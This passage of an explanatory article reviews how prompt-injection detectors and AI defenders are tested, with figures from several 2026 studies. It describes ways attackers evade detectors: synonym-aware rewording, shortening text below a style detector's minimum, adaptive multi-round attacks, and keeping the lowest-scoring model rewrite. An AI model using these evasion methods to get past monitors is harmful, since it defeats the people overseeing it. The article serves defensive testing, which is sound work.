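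The low scores matter most in a cascade, where the slower, better judge checks only the inputs with uncertain scores. An attack that scores 0.002 would skip that check.

### Why recalibration didn't rescue the classifiers

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match the facts, so that about 30% of the items it scores at 0.3 are attacks. The usual measure sorts items into bins by score and averages the gaps:

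*E* = Σ (*nᵢ* / *N*) |*sᵢ* − *aᵢ*|,

where bin *i* holds *nᵢ* of the *N* items, *sᵢ* is their average score and *aᵢ* is the share that are attacks. On the test with planted scams, the larger PromptGuard had an error of 0.062, which looks good. But a detector that scored every text at zero would have had an error of 0.072, because only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks. If one text in 1,000 were an attack, that useless detector would have an error of 0.001. Biswas proves the general version, which is that *m* attacks scored near zero can add at most *m* / *N* to the error. On the 60 attacks alone, PromptGuard's scores fell short of 1 by 0.907 on average.

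Resetting a detector's threshold using the kind of harmless text it will meet can limit false alarms. When Biswas did this, setting the thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless documents, recall fell because the old thresholds had caught some attacks only by flagging many harmless documents too. At the new thresholds, ProtectAI missed 98% of the planted scams and 99% of the hijacks. The larger PromptGuard missed 68% and 96%, and the smaller PromptGuard missed every hijack. No threshold would have made ProtectAI effective against hijacks, because it scored them below harmless documents more often than above them.

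The judge has a different problem. It ranked hijacks above harmless documents 91% of the time, and at the old threshold it flagged almost no harmless documents. A lower threshold should therefore catch more hijacks while still flagging few harmless documents, though we can't tell from the ranking figure how many it would catch at a 1% false-positive rate. A new threshold fixes only the judge's problem, so a developer whose detector misses attacks needs to know which problem it has.

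### Scoring the instruction inside its document

Biswas first scored the planted instructions without their surrounding documents, but later discarded those results. "Translate the answer into French" is an ordinary request when a user types it, but an injection when it appears in a supplier's email that the user wanted summarised. A detector given only that sentence lacks the context to distinguish the two cases.

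The surrounding text also changes the score. ProtectAI gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 when they were in a document. Length didn't cause the drop, since the instructions scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of ordinary prose but 0.600 with the same amount of meaningless filler. Testing only bare instructions would have made ProtectAI look much better than it is in use. Both versions of PromptGuard scored the instructions close to zero with or without a document, apparently because they respond to harmful wording, which these instructions lacked.

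Biswas made two other early mistakes that other researchers could repeat. A detector trained on direct prompts flagged nearly every document, harmless or not, because it had learned to recognise unfamiliar subject matter. The original list of attacks also included requests, such as one to recommend a book, that a detector is arguably right to let through, so Biswas removed them.

The final test still has gaps. The texts containing planted instructions had a median length of only 19 tokens, so most were closer to snippets than to whole emails. They all came from one benchmark, and the instruction was always at the end of the text.

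### The best detector depends on the test

In a wider comparison in May 2026, Akinrele and Gowda trained several detectors on 694 prompts and tested them alongside LLM Guard, a released toolkit whose injection scanner uses ProtectAI v2. One test set mixed harmful requests with ordinary ones, another mixed injections with harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, and the largest was a standard injection benchmark. The table shows the share of attacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate.

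| Detector | Harmful requests | Injections among suspicious-looking harmless prompts | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 28% | 54% | 15% |
| DeBERTa | 52% | 60% | 29% |
| RoBERTa | 58% | 35% | 31% |
| LLM Guard | 21% | 0.3% | 33% |

The best detector differs from test to test and also depends on the false-positive rate allowed. LLM Guard leads on the standard benchmark but is almost useless on the test where harmless prompts look suspicious, catching no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. On that same test, the simple word-frequency detector overtakes DeBERTa at a 10% false-positive rate, catching 75% of attacks against 64%. For attacks that extract a system's instructions, Gakh and Bahsi similarly recommend Vigil where false alarms must be rare and Rebuff for average needs.

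Some of these leads are fragile. DeBERTa's 60% is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. Shire and Kim trained their own DeBERTa classifier five times with different random seeds, and the threshold that gave the best F1 on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. A developer who retrains a detector therefore has to set its threshold again, even if the data and model haven't changed.

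### Fifteen rounds instead of one

All of these comparisons used attacks fixed in advance. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains by trying again. Its targets were language models with no separate detector in front, so its results are about how to test a defence, not any detector's accuracy.

In each of 21 scenarios, a defending model does a task, such as drafting replies to support tickets, and an attacking model controls part of what it reads. After each round, the attacker sees the defender's reply and the score, then writes a new attempt. The defender starts afresh each round. Ordinary code checks whether the attack worked, for example by looking for a secret in the output. A run ends at the first success or after 15 rounds.

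| Defending model | Attacks successful in the first round | Attacks successful within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Each row covers 315 runs. Newer models have since replaced all three defenders. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so none of these figures is an upper limit. In the abstract of their ICML 2026 paper, Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0%, but the full text has slightly lower figures.

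Repetition alone could have produced increases of this size. If each attempt on Gemini had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 14% of the time. But a separate experiment on three scenarios suggests that attackers learned from earlier attempts. With the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while attackers that couldn't see them succeeded in none of 36.

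The choice of attacker mattered about as much as the choice of defender. Opus succeeded in 17% of its runs as the attacker and GPT-5.4 in 5%, so a low success rate may just mean the tester used a weak attacker. Together, the three attackers found about twice as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though they also had three times as many runs.

Jain and colleagues also replayed the inputs from 62 successful runs. The inputs worked 67% of the time against the model they had originally beaten and 12% of the time against the other two. A developer who tests a new system with attacks written for an old one will therefore usually overestimate how secure the new system is.

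Memory also helps the defender. In another experiment, attacks succeeded in 57% of runs when the defender started afresh each round and in 31% when it could see the earlier attempts. An assistant that opens every email in a new session doesn't have this advantage.

Nasr and colleagues used much greater resources and achieved a success rate above 90% against most of the twelve defences mentioned earlier. They presented this work at USENIX Security in 2026.

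### An engine with 34 detectors

An attack adapted to one detector may fail against another that works differently. When Biswas added text addressed to the detector to about 210 attacks, the Qwen judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The same text reduced ProtectAI's miss rate from 68% to 19% and the larger PromptGuard model's from 56% to 4%, because the classifiers flagged the extra wording as suspicious.

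In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested this idea on prompt-shield, an open-source engine with 34 detectors. The paper first appeared in April 2026, and Munirathinam added these tests in July. One detector compares a text with known attack phrases and counts listed synonyms as near matches. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after Munirathinam reworded them with the synonym list in mind. Another looks for abrupt changes in writing style and needs at least 100 tokens to do so. It caught all 20 attacks in a second set, but none of the shortened versions.

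The full engine caught all 20 shortened attacks, but its semantic classifier (a trained model based on DeBERTa) also caught all 20 by itself. The other detectors added nothing on this test, so it supports combining detectors less than it appears to. With the classifier switched off, the engine caught 14. Munirathinam hadn't adapted the attacks to the classifier, so the 14 are a better indication of what the engine would catch if an attacker evaded it. Biswas's results suggest that evading such a classifier isn't hard.

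Munirathinam then built 50 business documents from templates and planted injections in 30 of them, wording each one like the surrounding text. The engine caught 22 of the 30 (73%) and flagged two of the 20 harmless documents. The classifier was switched off for this test, so the comparable result on the shortened attacks is the 14 out of 20 (70%) that the engine caught without it. It is unknown whether the classifier would have caught the other eight injections.

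Detection depended heavily on the injection's goal. The engine caught all 18 injections that tried to steal data, misuse tools or give the model a new role, but only four of the 12 that tried to override or reveal the model's instructions. These figures are rough because there were so few documents. Two false alarms in 20 are consistent with a true false-positive rate of about 3% to 30%.

The style detector caught none of the 30 injections, although it had scored perfectly on documents Munirathinam had built earlier, in which the injections were in capital letters. Run alone, it also flagged two harmless documents. Those are probably the engine's two false alarms. If so, the engine without the style detector would have avoided both without missing any additional attacks.

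*Agent-as-a-Proxy* (Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested four monitors from different companies together and found that 3.5% of the adaptive attacks that had compromised the agent got past all four.

### What a sound test reports

Miss rates can be compared only between detectors that have the same false-positive rate on the same harmless text. In Biswas's main table, ProtectAI and the larger PromptGuard both missed 69% of hijacks, but ProtectAI flagged nearly three times as many harmless documents. The harmless sample must also be large enough to set a reliable threshold. One percent of 399 prompts is about four, so a few unusual prompts could have shifted all of Biswas's thresholds. Showing with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 harmless texts with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

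The harmless texts used to test a detector should come from the system's own traffic, because examples written for the test can mislead. When Shire and Kim added harmless prompts that resembled attacks to the training data, false alarms nearly disappeared on similar prompts they had written themselves, but most remained on prompts from public collections. Format also affects false alarms. Their DeBERTa classifier flagged 38% of difficult harmless prompts. After software reformatted some of these prompts, for example to look like tool output, the classifier flagged 81%. A detector that will read tool outputs should therefore be tested on harmless tool outputs.

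A report should state whether the attacker could read the detector's code, see its scores or learn only whether an email got through, because these are very different positions. It should also give the success rate after one attempt, after ten and so on up to the limit, and name the model or people doing the attacking. A reader who saw only the final figure from Jain and colleagues' test couldn't tell that single attempts almost never worked.

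An attack that gets past a detector does harm only if it then works, so a test should also run the whole system. Biswas gave the 210 documents with planted instructions to two small Qwen models, which obeyed 41% and 43% of the instructions. ProtectAI and the larger PromptGuard missed between 53% and 68% of the instructions that worked. Missed attacks worked about as often as caught ones, so the detectors gave no extra protection against the attacks that worked.

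A test needs an explicit definition of attack success. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successes in 945 runs under their main rules, and 152 when they looked for protected text anywhere in the output, including in refusals. Some of the extra cases only repeated text that the attacker had supplied. A whole-system test should also count how many harmless tasks the system completes. In a related competition, the median team's defended system gave a helpful answer to 96.6% of ordinary requests at the first attempt.

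### Attackers with limits

Developers may object that nobody attacking a real product has unlimited attempts, full knowledge of the defence and a large computing budget. This is a fair objection to the strongest tests, and the first-round results support it. An attacker with one attempt and no feedback will usually fail against current models.

However, some of the attacks described here took very little effort. In Biswas's adaptive attack, an ordinary language model wrote four rewordings of each injection, and the software kept the one with the lowest detector score. This raised the larger PromptGuard's miss rate from 59% to 99% and ProtectAI's from 65% to 87%. Both detectors are free to download, so an attacker could do the same on their own computer without anyone noticing the failed attempts. Attackers can't do this with a private detector, but they can often buy the product that contains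 it, as the winner of LLMail-Inject pointed out.

Rewording made the injections less effective. The originals worked on a small Qwen model 38% of the time, compared with 15% for rewordings chosen to evade PromptGuard and 20% for those chosen to evade ProtectAI. The share that both got past the detector and worked was 15% for PromptGuard and 16% for ProtectAI. In the larger test, which used no rewording, those shares were 23% and 29%. The attacker would therefore have done better overall to leave the injections alone, which is not apparent from a miss rate of 99%. A more careful attacker could keep only the rewordings that still work, or send both versions, so Biswas treats these results as a lower bound.

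Developers can also enforce the limits. Prompt-shield counts each sender's near misses, texts that score just below the blocking threshold, and lowers the threshold for senders with too many. In a simple test with a normal threshold of 0.70, it passed ten texts that scored 0.65 and then blocked an eleventh from the same sender that scored 0.63. This can slow an attacker who has to experiment on the live system. Prompt-shield wouldn't have counted the attacks that Biswas's classifiers missed, because those attacks scored far below a normal threshold.
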